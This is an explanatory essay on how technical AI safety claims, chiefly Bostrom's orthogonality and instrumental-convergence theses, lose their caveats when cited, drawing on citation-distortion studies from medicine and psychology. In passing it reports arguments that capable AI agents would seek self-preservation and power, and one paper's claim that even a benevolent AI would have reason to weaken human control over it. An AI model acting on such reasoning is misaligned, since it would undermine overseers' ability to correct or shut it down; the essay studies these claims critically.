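# How technical AI safety claims lose their caveats as they spread

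## What is a caveat, and when has a claim lost one?

Several founding claims of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, are older than the systems people now apply them to, and their authors stated them with conditions. One is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. In the abstract of *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom wrote that the thesis holds "with some caveats". Some one-line summaries leave out both that phrase and "more or less". The reference entry *orthogonality thesis* on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated AI risk, opens by stating that an agent "can have any combination of intelligence level and final goal". *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems,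 states that "an arbitrarily intelligent system can have arbitrary final goals".

One of Bostrom's exceptions is a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. The LessWrong entry includes much the same case further down, under the heading "Pathological Cases", so it contradicts its own opening line. That omission will mislead hardly anyone about anything important, but others matter more. For example, changing "could" to "will" turns a remark about which machines are possible into a forecast.

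A caveat is a condition, limit or degree of uncertainty that is part of a claim. Removing it produces a different claim, usually a stronger one that needs more evidence.

A few other terms come up often. An agent is anything that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person or a chess program. Its final goals are what it pursues for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are what it pursues because they help with something else. Bostrom's example is filing a tax return, which few people want to do for its own sake but which prevents trouble that would get in the way of most other things they want. A second thesis in the same 2012 paper, instrumental convergence, is that some instrumental goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue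 them. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For an imaginary machine that cares only about paperclips, that number could be how many paperclips there are. Alignment is the task of making an AI system's goals match what people want from it.

### Five things a restatement can change

A conditional claim is one that its author asserts only if stated assumptions hold. Mathematics has clear examples. For more than a century, nobody could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are spread along the number line. Mathematicians still proved hundreds of results of the form "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", as the mathematician Kit Yates recalls in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Each proof established the whole if-then sentence, so anyone who quoted only the second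 half was asserting something the proof had not shown.

Claims about AI are rarely so tidy. The condition may sit in an adverb, or in a definition several pages back, and it is easy to lose one without noticing. A restatement (any later version of a claim, from a citation to a slogan) can change five things:

- *Modal strength*: whether something is possible, likely or certain. Bostrom wrote that intelligence and goals "could in principle" combine in nearly any way; David Denkenberger and three co-authors later cited Bostrom for the statement that a machine's goals "are essentially arbitrary", an example collected in *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.
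- *Quantity*: whether the claim covers some cases, most or all. Bostrom's instrumental goals help with "a wide range of final goals"; according to Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, sufficiently capable goal-directed agents converge on them "whatever their terminal goal", terminal being another word for final.
- *Conditions*: the assumptions or the setting. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, on whose work Bostrom drew, described "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted"; a summary in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) has any efficient goal-directed system showing them, and the "unless" has disappeared.
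- *Subject*: whether the claim is about an ideal agent, a trained model or "AI" in general. A theorem that Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 concerns agents that always act in the best possible way for their goal, so "AI systems seek power" is a sentence about something else.
- *Evidential status*: whether the claim is a conjecture, a theorem or a measurement. Bostrom offered to be "briefly arguing for" two theses; Clark calls instrumental convergence a "well-established result".

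The five can change separately or together. The sentence from *Architectural Wisdom* ends with "without contradiction", so its modal strength is still that of a logical possibility, as in Bostrom, but the quantity has grown from nearly any goal to any goal at all. "AI will seek power" differs from Bostrom's second thesis in at least four respects: "likely" has become "will", "many" agents have become all of them, the range of situations is gone, and the subject is now whatever a reader takes "AI" to mean.

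Writers can understate a claim's evidential status as well as overstate it. Describing a proved theorem as speculation changes its status just as surely as describing a conjecture as a result.

### Telling a loss from its lookalikes

Every summary drops words, so comparing its wording with the original's reveals little about whether a caveat was lost. A better test is to compare the new sentence with the evidence. A claim has lost a caveat if evidence supported the original version, but neither the original author's evidence nor any other evidence supports the restatement. Four other things look much like a lost caveat on the page.

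Background sections in papers often shorten claims harmlessly. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) summarizes the orthogonality thesis in one loose sentence, roughly that training a very capable system "doesn't guarantee" that the system will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. This leaves out Bostrom's axes and the exceptions, but it is no stronger than what Bostrom argued for, and a reader who knew nothing else about the thesis would get a fair idea of its strength.

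Sometimes a writer can drop a condition because someone has shown that it holds. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI system Claude and written as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A writer may now delete "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" from any theorem that had no other condition. The theorem's older proof still does not establish the unconditional result by itself, but it does when combined with Alpöge's proof.

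As part of that verification, the communities put the standard wording of the hypothesis in a separate file, then used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement and not a similar one. Restatements in ordinary prose cannot be checked that exactly. Careful readers may disagree about whether "largely independent" (the phrase in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*) means the same as "could in principle be combined".

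An overstatement can also be there from the start. In the abstract of his 2012 paper, Bostrom wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals "will pursue similar intermediary goals". In the body, he wrote that "almost any intelligent agent" is likely to pursue some of these goals, and then formally stated that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The arguments that follow are full of exceptions and trade-offs, and they fit the last and weakest of these three versions best. A journalist who wrote that such machines *will* pursue similar goals would be going beyond Bostrom's evidence but quoting him correctly, so a reader would need to check the original before blaming the journalist for the overstatement.

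A word can also change meaning while the sentence around it stays the same. Bostrom took "orthogonal" from geometry, where intelligence and goals are like two axes of a graph and possible agents can sit at almost any point. The most popular answers in the statistics forum threads cited by *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* explain "orthogonal" as "not correlated". Someone who reads an accurate quotation of Bostrom with that meaning in mind will conclude that we can't infer anything about a machine's likely goals from its intelligence, which is a far stronger claim than his.

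"Intelligence" causes similar trouble. Bostrom meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that Bostrom's thesis fails for large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, because they pick up human values along with human knowledge. For Heylighen, a "truly intelligent" agent must be flexible about its aims, and an agent obsessed with one goal could manage only a narrow niche. This disagreement is partly about the word, but Heylighen also argues that a single-goal planner would face more possible sequences of events than any physical computer could examine. If that computational argument is right, it would count against Bostrom's thesis even under his own definition, while the argument about what "truly intelligent" means mostly would not.

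The evidence test does not always give a clear answer. Clark's phrase "well-established result" is one example. Bostrom's 2012 paper alone would not justify it, since the paper contains informal arguments and no theorem or measurement. Clark also lists later work: the 2021 theorem on optimal behaviour, a 2022 extension to a wider class of decision-makers, and a 2023 analysis of agents that learn their goals in training. But this work supports a narrower claim than the sentence in Clark's introduction, which is about goal-directed agents "independent of their terminal objectives". Clark says a few pages later that the 2021 theorem covers most goals of a certain kind, given certain symmetries in the environment, and "not literally all". Clark adds that nobody yet knows whether today's leading trained systems represent being shut down as undesirable, and cites the philosopher Gallow, who thinks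 instrumental convergence is weaker than claimed.

Clark's paper contains the caveats, but one sentence copied from its introduction does not, and neither does the first line of the LessWrong entry. It seems fairest to judge a work by its full text and a quotation by only the words quoted, while remembering that other people will mostly see the quotation.

A sentence can fail the test and still be true. *A tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes three claims: that unfriendly AI is possible, that there is a substantial chance of it, and that it is nearly certain. It argues that arguments for the possibility have "virtually no bearing" on the probability, so anyone who thinks unfriendly AI is likely needs separate evidence, which may well exist. Critics of AI safety who show that a writer dropped "in principle" have shown that the cited argument doesn't support the writer's conclusion,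 but they make a mistake too if they treat this as a refutation of the conclusion itself.

### Whose restatements, and how many?

Critics drop conditions too. Bostrom's second thesis is that certain instrumental goals are useful for "a wide range" of final goals. Two papers from August 2026 extend this to every final goal. Clark's paper, which argues that even an AI with a benevolent goal would have reason to weaken human control over it, says that agents converge on certain instrumental goals whatever they ultimately want. Heylighen's paper, which ends by dismissing the scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, says that these goals "will help you to achieve *any* goal".

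The change makes the danger look more general in Clark's paper, although Clark quotes Bostrom's exact wording immediately afterwards, so a reader can see the difference. In Heylighen's paper, it makes the claim easier to refute, because one goal that gives no reason to gather power would refute "any" but not "a wide range". Heylighen's main objection doesn't depend on this, because it is about what computers could ever calculate and would be much the same with Bostrom's wording restored.

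Examples like these show what changed and what the new wording allowed people to conclude, but not how common such changes are. The restatements most worth tracing are the influential ones, such as textbooks, popular books, widely watched talks and the reference pages that newcomers read first, and those are not a fair sample of everything written on the subject. A search for distortion is also more likely to turn up distortions than the many sentences that cite Bostrom accurately.

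Asking people what they think a thesis means has not reliably shown how often caveats are lost. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* reports two online polls by its author. In one, 14 of 16 respondents said the orthogonality thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals, though they could have read "no relationship" as "no strict logical implication". In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 picked options describing mere theoretical possibility, but an early comment calling the stronger reading clearly false may have put people off choosing it. The post gives an estimate of 20% to 80% for the share of effective altruists familiar with the thesis who take it in the stronger sense. Measuring the rate would require a proper sample of restatements, each checked against its source. Researchers who study citation and science news have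 collected such samples in other fields.

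## How often do scientific claims change as they are cited and reported?

Sociologists described how claims shed their qualifiers before anyone had counted many cases. In the 1970s Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar studied a hormone laboratory much as anthropologists might study a village, and paid close attention to what its scientists wrote. Latour and Woolgar (1979), in *An Anthropologist Visits the Laboratory*, a chapter of their book *Laboratory Life*, arranged scientific statements on a scale, from the least fact-like to the most:

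1. Conjectures, which mostly appear at the end of a paper or in private conversation.
2. Claims that come with a remark about the evidence, such as "it is unlikely that".
3. Claims that come with a source, or with an appeal to general opinion.
4. Flat statements, typical of textbooks.
5. Facts that everyone in the field takes for granted and rarely states, except to a newcomer.

Latour and Woolgar called the extra words in the lower steps "modalities". One of their examples concerns GH.RH, a hormone that triggers the release of growth hormone. Removing the modality from "The structure of GH.RH was reported to be X" gives "The structure of GH.RH is X". In their account, scientists in the laboratory were always trying to get other scientists to drop the modalities from the laboratory's claims.

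They tracked citations of one of the laboratory's papers, which reported that a synthetic substance inhibits growth hormone in rats as well as the natural one does. Between 1974 and 1977, 53 papers cited it. Thirty-one citations simply used the conclusion as a fact in an introduction. Four papers confirmed it with new data, and one raised doubts about a measurement behind one of the figures.

Scientists ought to drop a qualifier once others have confirmed a result, so losing one isn't necessarily distortion, and a count like this one can't separate justified changes from careless ones. Latour and Woolgar also pointed out a weakness in their own scale. Depending on the context, adding a reference can make a sentence sound less certain, because it reminds readers that somebody had to establish the point, or more certain, because the sentence no longer looks like an unsupported assertion.

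In *Accommodating Science* (1986), the rhetoric scholar Fahnestock applied the scale to popular science writing, comparing research reports in the journal *Science* with short pieces on the same work in a popular magazine from the same publisher. The discoverer of a flesh-eating tropical bee had written that the bees "appear to" break flesh down with a secretion, and that their behaviour suggested they pass the food to other workers in the nest. The magazine reported both as fact. It also called the bee "the only species that cannot carry pollen", although the discoverer had not claimed it was the only one.

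Fahnestock's most serious example is a 1980 report by the psychologists Camilla Benbow and Julian Stanley on mathematically gifted children. They wrote "We favor the hypothesis that" sex differences in mathematics result from superior male ability, and added that their data fitted many other hypotheses. *Newsweek* accurately quoted the words after "that" but left out the opening phrase, so the hypothesis appeared as a conclusion. Benbow and Stanley had omitted a group of eighth-graders when they described their most extreme results, because it had only 22 members. *Newsweek* also reported a striking result from that group.

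Fahnestock picked these pairs to illustrate a pattern and did not count how often it occurs. At least one pair is a partial exception, because the magazine item about a possible cancer gene kept some hedges, saying that researchers "believe" they have found a gene that "may have caused" a patient's tumour. In a piece on hibernating bears, the added certainty came from the lead scientist rather than the journalist. The scientist told the magazine that the bears turn a waste product into protein, a claim that appears nowhere in the research report.

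### One claim about a muscle disease

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one claim through the medical literature. Many papers state that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, builds up in and injures the muscle fibres of patients with the muscle disease sporadic inclusion body myositis. Greenberg searched the PubMed index for every English-language paper that addressed this claim up to October 2007 and found 242, with 675 citations supporting their statements about it. A second investigator checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers.

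Greenberg sorted the problems into three groups. *Citation bias* is the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. Four papers with supportive data, all from one laboratory, received 94% of 214 citations to original data. Six papers with data that weakened or refuted the claim received the other 6%. Three of those six came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two more of the six came from the same laboratory as the supportive papers. Its members never cited one of the two again, though they cited other original data on β amyloid 104 times.

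Citation bias can strengthen a claim even when every sentence is accurate. A reader could check each citation of the four supportive papers, find it faithful, and still believe something the full evidence doesn't support. Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the comparable critical papers available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the network's authorities, the papers a standard algorithm identifies as most influential.

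*Amplification* is growth in support for a claim without new data, as authors cite reviews and other papers that contain none. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while critical citations reached only 21. Greenberg also counted citation paths, which are chains of references linking one paper to another. Supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553, and 95% of all paths ran through four reviews by the same research group.

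The number of paths exaggerates the growth, because paths multiply. If three new papers each cite the same two reviews, and each review cites four experiments, there are 14 citations but 24 paths from the new papers to the experiments. The share of paths that passed through four reviews is more informative, because a qualifier missing from those reviews would be missing from most paths a reader could follow to the data.

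*Invention* covers several ways that citing a work can create a fact the work did not contain. Greenberg found 27 papers that addressed whether β amyloid builds up before other abnormalities appear. One early paper had suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes". A later paper cited it to state, without qualification, that the deposits come first. Greenberg calls this transmutation, the conversion of a hypothesis into a fact through citation alone. Of the 37 citations supporting this point about timing, nine were to papers that did not discuss timing.

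Three later papers also cited a study as confirmation when it had reported something close to the opposite. The study found neither β amyloid nor the protein it comes from in three of five patients, and found it in only a few fibres in the other two. Greenberg allows that "confirm" is perhaps open to interpretation here, but considers the later statements at least exaggerated.

Some of these distortions also appeared in funding applications. Greenberg requested 27 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded and received nine, eight of which contained citation bias or invention. The nine seemed to be the ones most relevant to the claim, so they are not a random sample of grants.

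The study is unusually thorough, but it covers only one claim, which Greenberg chose for its importance to patients, so the 94% is not an estimate for medicine as a whole. Greenberg also did not test whether β amyloid damages muscle, and a badly cited claim can still be true. Dong, Huang and Zhou (2018), in *Distortions in Scientific Literature*, repeated the analysis on the same network and began to automate parts of it. Their abstract describes the method but not how closely the results matched, and reusing the same network could not show whether other claims have spread in the same way.

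There is some evidence of a similar pattern elsewhere. *Citation distortions in the literature on the serotonin transporter linked polymorphic region* examines a claimed link between a gene variant and activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion. Evidence for the link weakened over time, but belief in it does not seem to have fallen as much. The paper suggests that one reason may be that researchers prefer to cite positive studies.

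### The opioid letter

Readers can recognize the best-known lost caveat in medicine without the specialist knowledge that the β amyloid example requires. It comes from a five-sentence letter that Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980. They had looked at the records of 39,946 hospital inpatients, roughly a third of whom had received narcotics, as Becker recounts in a *BMJ* editorial. According to JournalFeed's *How A 5-Sentence NEJM Letter Caused the Opioid Epidemic* (2017), only four of those nearly 12,000 patients became addicted, which is about one in 3,000.

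The letter covered only patients in hospital. Doctors can't infer from a low rate of addiction after a brief stay what will happen to someone who takes opioids at home for months for a bad back. In 2017 Pamela Leung and colleagues published an analysis of every citation of the letter they could find. They found 608, compared with a median of 11 for similar letters in the same journal. Of the citing articles, 439 used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids. The hospital setting was left out of 491, or about 81% (The Washington Times, 2017).

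Some of those 491 articles may have been about hospital patients, in which case the omission would have done little harm. Others also exaggerated the finding. CBS News reported on one that said "This pain population with no abuse history is literally at no risk for addiction". The writer kept the letter's restriction that the four patients had no history of addiction, but left out the hospital setting and changed a low risk to no risk.

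Leung and colleagues wrote, "We believe that this citation pattern contributed to" the North American opioid crisis. The words "we believe" matter because a count of citations cannot show how many prescriptions the letter influenced. Some of the coverage dropped them. WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers Regrets That It Fed The Opioid Crisis* (2017) says that misrepresentations of the letter "led to a dramatic increase" in prescribing, though it includes the researchers' cautious sentence soon afterwards. JournalFeed's headline says that the letter "caused" the epidemic, while its text says that misrepresentation of the letter "contributed".

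### From famous cases to whole fields

The opioid letter drew close study because its citations were inaccurate, so cases like it can't show how common the problem is. Cory Cobb and colleagues (2024) sampled 3,347 citing claims from top psychology journals. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) reports that about 19% of those claims either omitted crucial nuances or entirely misrepresented the earlier research.

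The rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. *Cite the Good Cite*, an advice article for researchers from the Association for Psychological Science, cites the same work by Cobb for an estimate that one in ten citations completely mischaracterise a study's findings. Together, the two figures suggest that lost nuance and outright error were about equally common. The article also refers to citations "in psychology", but the sample came from leading journals, and citations in other journals may be more or less accurate.

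Chen and colleagues wanted to measure accuracy on a scale that no team of human readers could manage. They used software to search about 42 million papers for sentences that report a finding from a single cited source. They then looked in each cited paper for sentences that state results or conclusions. A model that Dustin Wright and colleagues had trained for the purpose scored how closely two sentences convey the same scientific information, from 1 for completely different claims to 5 for identical ones. Authors rarely say which sentence of a cited paper they mean, so Chen and colleagues matched each citing sentence with the highest-scoring sentence from the cited paper. This produced 13 million pairs, most of which scored around 3.5.

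Scores were higher when authors cited recent papers, papers in their own field, freely available papers, or their own earlier work. Scores were lower when the first author was more senior, and medium-sized teams had the highest scores. These are correlations. Chen and colleagues suggest that senior researchers may pay less attention to individual citations, but they did not test that explanation.

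They also looked for a "telephone effect", named after the game in which players whisper a message from one to the next. They compared about 50,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and year, that cited the same claim from the same original. One paper in each pair cited only the original, while the other also cited an intermediary, a paper that itself cited the original. The papers with an intermediary scored 0.06 lower on average, and they tended to cite the original less faithfully when the intermediary had done so.

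That is a small difference on a scale from 1 to 5. Losses might accumulate over a long chain, but the comparison covers only a single step and did not test this. It also can't show that the intermediary caused the difference, because authors may cite a paper without reading it, and those who cite intermediaries may differ in other ways from those who don't.

A citation can also lose a caveat and still be rated faithful. In one example that Chen and colleagues give of a faithful citation, the original authors wrote that exposing a fetus to music and its mother's speech "is associated with" fewer autistic-like behaviours. The citing authors wrote that it "might prevent traits of ASD" (autism spectrum disorder). The pair scored 4.147 even though the citing authors had turned an association into a possible cause. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their score combines several kinds of similarity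 and does not directly measure miscitation.

Keeping the best match has a similar drawback. If authors state a result boldly in one place and carefully in another, a citation that repeats the bold version will get a high score. The abstract of Bostrom's 2012 paper, for example, is bolder than its formal thesis. The method also covers only sentences that state results or conclusions, so a citation could drop a condition found in a definition or a description of methods without affecting its score. The 13 million pairs are good evidence about which citations stay close to their sources, but they don't show how many citations lose a caveat.

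### Press releases, news and the papers themselves

Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) checked whether exaggerations in health news were already in the press releases journalists received. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, they compared 462 press releases on health research from 20 leading British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. They counted three kinds of exaggeration relative to the paper: more direct advice to readers, stronger causal claims, and bolder inferences from animals to humans.

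| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it, if the release did | News stories that had it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration was therefore already in the university's press release. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some findings may be easy for anyone to exaggerate. But the gaps are large, and journalists who received a careful release mostly wrote a careful story, at least on these three points.

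News coverage can weaken scientific claims as well as strengthen them. In *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, Wright (2022) argues that sorting scientific statements into true and false misses the subtler changes that are common in science journalism. Wright instead matches texts that discuss the same finding and measures what changed between them. With this approach, Wright and colleagues found that journalists often lower the certainty of claims from abstracts, but overstate findings from limitations sections.

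This is compatible with Sumner's results, because Sumner's team looked for particular kinds of exaggeration in health news, and a story can give bolder advice than a paper while sounding less sure about the finding behind it. But it is evidence against the idea that certainty rises at every step from the laboratory to the newspaper. The result on limitations sections is more worrying than an equal amount of exaggeration elsewhere, because researchers put many of their caveats in those sections.

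Sumner's team treated the journal paper as the standard of accuracy, so they could not detect overstatement already in the paper. The telephone-effect study contains a mild example. Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that they "establish" the effect, but in their results section they write that intermediary sources "may contribute" to lower fidelity, which is better wording for a matched comparison.

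In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a tool to detect this kind of mismatch in machine-learning research. They extracted 10,641 claims that researchers had made about their own work in the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, two of the field's main conferences. Language models searched the rest of each paper for relevant evidence and rated how far the claim went beyond it, from 0 for a well-stated claim to 1 for a clear overstatement. The models rated each claim using the paper alone and again with comments from the paper's reviewers, which raised the scores slightly on average.

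In one test, James and colleagues took a claim from a published paper and wrote stronger and weaker versions of it, leaving the evidence unchanged. The claim was about how a language model's internal representations of sentences move during training. A version that began "We formally prove" scored 0.85, since the evidence contained observations but no proof. A version that began "Our observations suggest" and described the movement as one of several factors scored 0.1. The tool can apparently detect changes in how well supported a claim is said to be, at least when the changes are this blatant.

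Its ratings are less reliable than the size of the dataset might suggest. Two people checked a sample of 30 claims with their evidence, and their agreement with the automated scores was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. James and colleagues also included only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score, which makes the sample more consistent but less typical. They do not report what share of claims in machine learning are overstated. Their abstract opens with a premise of the project, not a finding, when it says that rigour "tends to be sidelined in favour of bold statements".

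### What carries over to AI safety

The percentages probably don't apply to AI safety. Almost all of this evidence is from medicine and psychology, except for the machine-learning papers and the citation pairs, which came from many fields. Cobb's 19%, for example, doesn't show that one in five citations of Bostrom is wrong, because it applies only to the literature Cobb studied.

Lost caveats are easier to check for in some kinds of claim than in others. A medical claim usually rests on data from particular patients, and a reader can check whether a citing paper mentions who they were. The orthogonality thesis rests on a philosophical argument, so it has no equivalent of the 35 biopsied patients. To repeat Greenberg's analysis on the thesis, someone would have to separate papers that argue for or against it from papers that only mention it, and people would disagree about many of them. Mathematical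 claims are easier to check in one respect, because a theorem's assumptions are written down exactly. But the assumptions are often technical, and a writer who doesn't understand one may not realise that leaving it out changes the claim.

AI safety arguments also spread through forum posts, preprints, books and talks, which a PubMed search would mostly miss. These channels could raise or lower fidelity. Preprints and forum posts are usually free to read, and Chen and colleagues found higher fidelity for open-access papers. Forum readers can also object directly under a post and copy a source instead of paraphrasing it. In *Information cascades in scientific practice*, a LessWrong discussion of Greenberg's study, one commenter pasted in the results from the abstract, including the numbers. But forum posts don't need a reviewer's approval, and newcomers may read a summary page and never open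 the original.

Chen and colleagues found that citations were, on average, less faithful when the source was older or from another field. This gives some reason for concern, because both are true when a computer scientist cites Bostrom's 2012 philosophy paper today. It is unclear how much this matters, because the findings are averages and the measure of fidelity isn't very sensitive to caveats.

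The ways claims changed seem more likely to carry over to AI safety than the rates at which they changed. Writers outside medicine and psychology can also turn a hypothesis into a fact by citing it, or quote only the words after "we favor the hypothesis that". They can drop "could in principle" in the same way. Most of the paths in Greenberg's citation network ran through four reviews, which is a reason to check the most influential restatements first. If AI safety has similar bottlenecks, there are probably few enough to compare each with the original claims.

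## Does the orthogonality thesis say that intelligent machines will have arbitrary goals?

No, Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which machines people will build. People often confuse the two when they restate the thesis, and some of that confusion began in the early papers.

### Bostrom's conditions

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis in two sentences. The first is "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". The second restates this with the qualifiers "more or less" and "could in principle". The surrounding pages add several conditions.

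One caveat concerns the word "intelligence", by which Bostrom means skill at planning and means-ends reasoning. He distinguishes it from rationality with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner. Bostrom also allows that there may be moral facts that would move any fully rational agent, since a machine could plan brilliantly and still lack whatever else full rationality requires.

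The thesis is about "logically possible" agents, subject to what Bostrom calls "weak constraints". One is that a very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for complex motivations. Another is that an agent may only count as having a goal if the goal is connected to how it makes decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. The third concerns minds that can modify themselves, such as one that wants to be stupid.

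Bostrom puts the most practical caveat in a footnote, where he writes that the thesis "does not imply that it would be practically easy" to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans. Engineers might try to build a paperclip maximiser, or a kind machine, and fail.

Bostrom then lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. If its designers are competent, it will want what they intended. If they copied it from a human brain, it may inherit human motives. The third way is through instrumental goals. Including the first two would make little sense if he expected machines to have random goals.

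Still, Bostrom's abstract leaves out "in principle", and he told readers that the qualifications "should not obscure the main idea", so a reader who remembers only the main idea is to some extent following his advice.

### What changed in the 2014 book

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) repeats the passage with small edits. A blog post, *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), quotes both versions.

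| 2012 paper | 2014 book |
|---|---|
| Intelligence and motivation "can in this sense be thought of as" orthogonal axes | They "are in a sense orthogonal" |
| Each point on the graph is a possible agent, "modulo some weak constraints" | "Some qualifications could be added to this picture" |
| Complex motivations might need too much memory for a very unintelligent system | The limit remains, but memory now comes up only in the point about decision-making |
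| The qualifications "should not obscure the main idea" | They "must not be allowed to obscure the basic point", which is now about "independence" |
| "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary" | "orthogonal" |
| "could in principle" | "could in principle" |

Bostrom no longer calls the constraints weak and has dropped "freely vary" from the formal statement, which makes it more modest. But he has also dropped "possible agents" and now introduces the thesis with the word "independence", which makes it less modest. He had used "independence" in 2012 too, but in a passage explaining that a machine's behaviour might still be predictable. The thesis itself has the same modal strength in both versions.

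The blog post argues that the constraints were never weak, since limits on memory alone rule out countless goals, and that strictly speaking they refute the thesis. It then suggests a more modest version, that goals can vary much more among possible minds than we would expect from our experience of humans and animals. This version would still support most of Bostrom's argument against expecting machines to be like people.

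### Armstrong's narrower thesis

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if "taken literally", then defends a narrower version. It is hard to see, for example, how an agent that wants to be much less efficient could have become efficient. Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. Apart from those, he argues, "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals".

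The argument starts with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that pursues any reward signal about as well as any agent could. AIXI could never run on a real computer, but we can imagine giving it the task of designing a machine that could exist in our world and would share its goal. If AIXI would succeed, such a machine is possible. Anyone who thinks such a machine is impossible for some goal must also believe that a highly motivated human society, with huge resources and a million years, would fail to build an efficient machine with that goal.

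For machines that people could actually build, Armstrong points to the enormous range of human goals and suggests ways to extend it. If a human-level AI wanted to survive, a simple program could threaten to erase it unless it made progress towards some chosen goal. For superintelligence, Armstrong imagines an "oracle" that only answers questions. If engineers connected it to a human-level AI with any goal, the combined system would pursue that goal with superhuman skill. So anyone who denies the thesis for superintelligence has to say that nobody could build an oracle.

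Armstrong mainly argues against "convergence", the view that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that intelligence must bring kindness. But someone who expects 95% of superintelligences to be kind, and the rest to have all sorts of goals, also rejects convergence, and Armstrong's arguments give that person little reason to lower the estimate.

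Armstrong's wording is harder to interpret in the discussion of machines we could build. Armstrong says the arguments can't "prove" the thesis for these machines, and offers a version described as weaker, which is that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have". The word "could" keeps this a claim about possibility. But readers can easily take "extremely little constraint" to mean that we can predict almost nothing about a machine's goals from its intelligence, which is a stronger claim than the original thesis. Armstrong goes further in the abstract, which the journal's website shows by itself, by summarizing Bostrom's thesis as the idea that goals and intelligence levels "are independent of each other".

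Armstrong is careful on practical questions. He writes that the first AIs will come from particular teams, whose methods "will likely focus on a narrow target in the space of goals". The thesis is therefore useful to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

### Possible, likely or independent

Intelligence and goals can be orthogonal in Bostrom's sense and still be correlated. On a graph of people's heights and weights, the axes are at right angles and a person could in principle be at almost any point, but tall people still tend to be heavier. Bostrom's thesis is likewise about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and it doesn't predict which will be common.

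Armstrong's introduction encourages the misreading. It lists scientists whose politics and morals differed widely, from the humanitarian to the vindictive, and suggests that intelligence and ethics vary independently "to some extent". This is anecdotal evidence about a correlation in humans, whereas a single brilliant and cruel scientist would be enough to show that brilliance and cruelty can go together.

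The 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post with the two inconclusive polls connects this misreading to the strongest of its three claims, that unfriendly AI is nearly certain. If intelligence and goals were statistically independent, you could infer nothing, or almost nothing, about an agent's goals from its intelligence. People who believe this often add that only a tiny fraction of all goals are compatible with human survival, and conclude that AI is almost certain to be dangerous.

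### Restatements since 2012

The same post names three cases of prominent writers who seem to have adopted the independence reading. The clearest is the sentence about "essentially arbitrary" goals by Denkenberger and colleagues. The other two are weaker. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a scenario in which one AI agent designs ever better versions of itself, and writes that its aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. That is a forecast about one scenario, and the aims could differ without being hostile. Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, asked in a comment why we should expect to "hit the target" without "a specific reason" to think that AI goals will come from a tiny part of an enormous space. Miles combines the thesis with an assumption about how AIs get their goals.

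Careful restatements are just as old. John Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) explained what "more or less" was there to exclude. The same year, an online reading group on Bostrom's book suggested investigating whether intelligence and goals would be correlated in AIs that people actually build (*Superintelligence 9*). The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *orthogonality thesis* keeps "in principle", although it drops "more or less".

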